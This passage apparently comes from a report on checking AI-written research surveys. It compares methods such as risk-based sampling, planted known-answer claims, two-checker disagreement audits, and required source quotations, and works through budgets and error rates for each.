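Estimating p is the hard part. The think-aloud study suggests that tone doesn't help, because AI tools sound confident about everything. Automated checkers are a better guide. The best ones now find well over half of the errors planted in research papers, although they do worse on citations. Estimating c takes less expertise, because users know which decisions depend on a claim. The case for sampling by risk rests mainly on this reasoning, because direct comparisons with random sampling are lacking.

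### Hidden claims with known answers

An organisation that pays people to check surveys can mix in claims that it already knows to be true or false. This measures how far to trust the checkers, whether human or automated, although it doesn't find errors in the survey itself. The evidence for this method is strong, because hidden claims showed how often confident specialists were wrong. The results can also help estimate how many errors remain, much as software testers estimate remaining bugs by adding known faults to a program.

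Ten hidden claims would take up a third of a 30-claim budget and still give a very imprecise measure of recall, so using them suits organisations that can pool results from many surveys.

The survey's failure to mention Lahlou's theory suggests a similar test for omissions. An expert lists a few important papers and withholds the list from the AI. The share of those papers that the survey covers then gives a rough measure of how much it leaves out. Famous papers would make the result look too good, since a search is likely to find them.

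### Auditing disagreements

Two checkers can each judge all 300 claims, leaving a person to examine only those that at least one checker rejects. Suppose each checker rejects 70 per cent of the 15 false claims and 8 per cent of the 285 true ones, independently of the other. They would disagree on about 48 claims and both reject about 9, so the person would examine about 57. This would take 19 hours, compared with 100 hours for all 300 claims, and only one or two false claims would pass both checkers.

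That last figure is optimistic because models tend to miss the same errors. Choosing checkers from different developers may help. Neither checker should be the system that wrote the survey, since a model that checks its own text may repeat its misreading. A reader should also check a few claims that both checkers accepted, because nothing else in the procedure can reveal an error that both missed.

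The best evidence for this practice is the audit in which doctoral students became more accurate by settling disputes with AI agents, though they may have improved partly because they were more suspicious.

### A quoted passage for every claim

A user can require the survey to quote the source passage that supports each claim and give its location. A program can confirm that the quotation is there, and the reader then compares two short texts, the claim and the quotation. If that takes two minutes per claim, checking the whole survey takes ten hours.

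Lahlou and colleagues found that the best way to check AI summaries was to compare concrete details, such as sample sizes, with the source. Their AI-written reviews contained no direct quotations or page references, which made the comparison harder. The support for attaching a source passage to every claim is mostly indirect, because no experiment has yet measured how many more errors lay readers catch when they have those passages.

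An accurate passage can also mislead. One review correctly reported that nature conservation provided less than 10 per cent of income for 81 per cent of participating Dutch farms, and used this to question whether market-based change was viable. The cited paper had used the figures to show that subsidies were essential. In the gradient descent example, a quotation that began after the words "convex and smooth" would omit the condition that the survey had dropped. The passage should therefore include the claim's assumptions and the sentences around it.

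For new research, the equivalent is to link every reported number to the code and output that produced it. The full version of the social science system saved its code in this way. Misreported results were the main problem in 3 of its runs, compared with 18 of the automatic runs, though human approval may explain some of that difference.

A reader with ten hours could spend five comparing 150 claims with their quoted passages, three thoroughly checking the nine riskiest claims, and two thoroughly checking six claims chosen at random. Six random checks are too few to give a useful estimate of one survey's error rate, but a team that checked 50 surveys this way would have 300. If the checks were accurate, that would be enough to estimate an overall error rate of 5 per cent to within about 2.5 percentage points.
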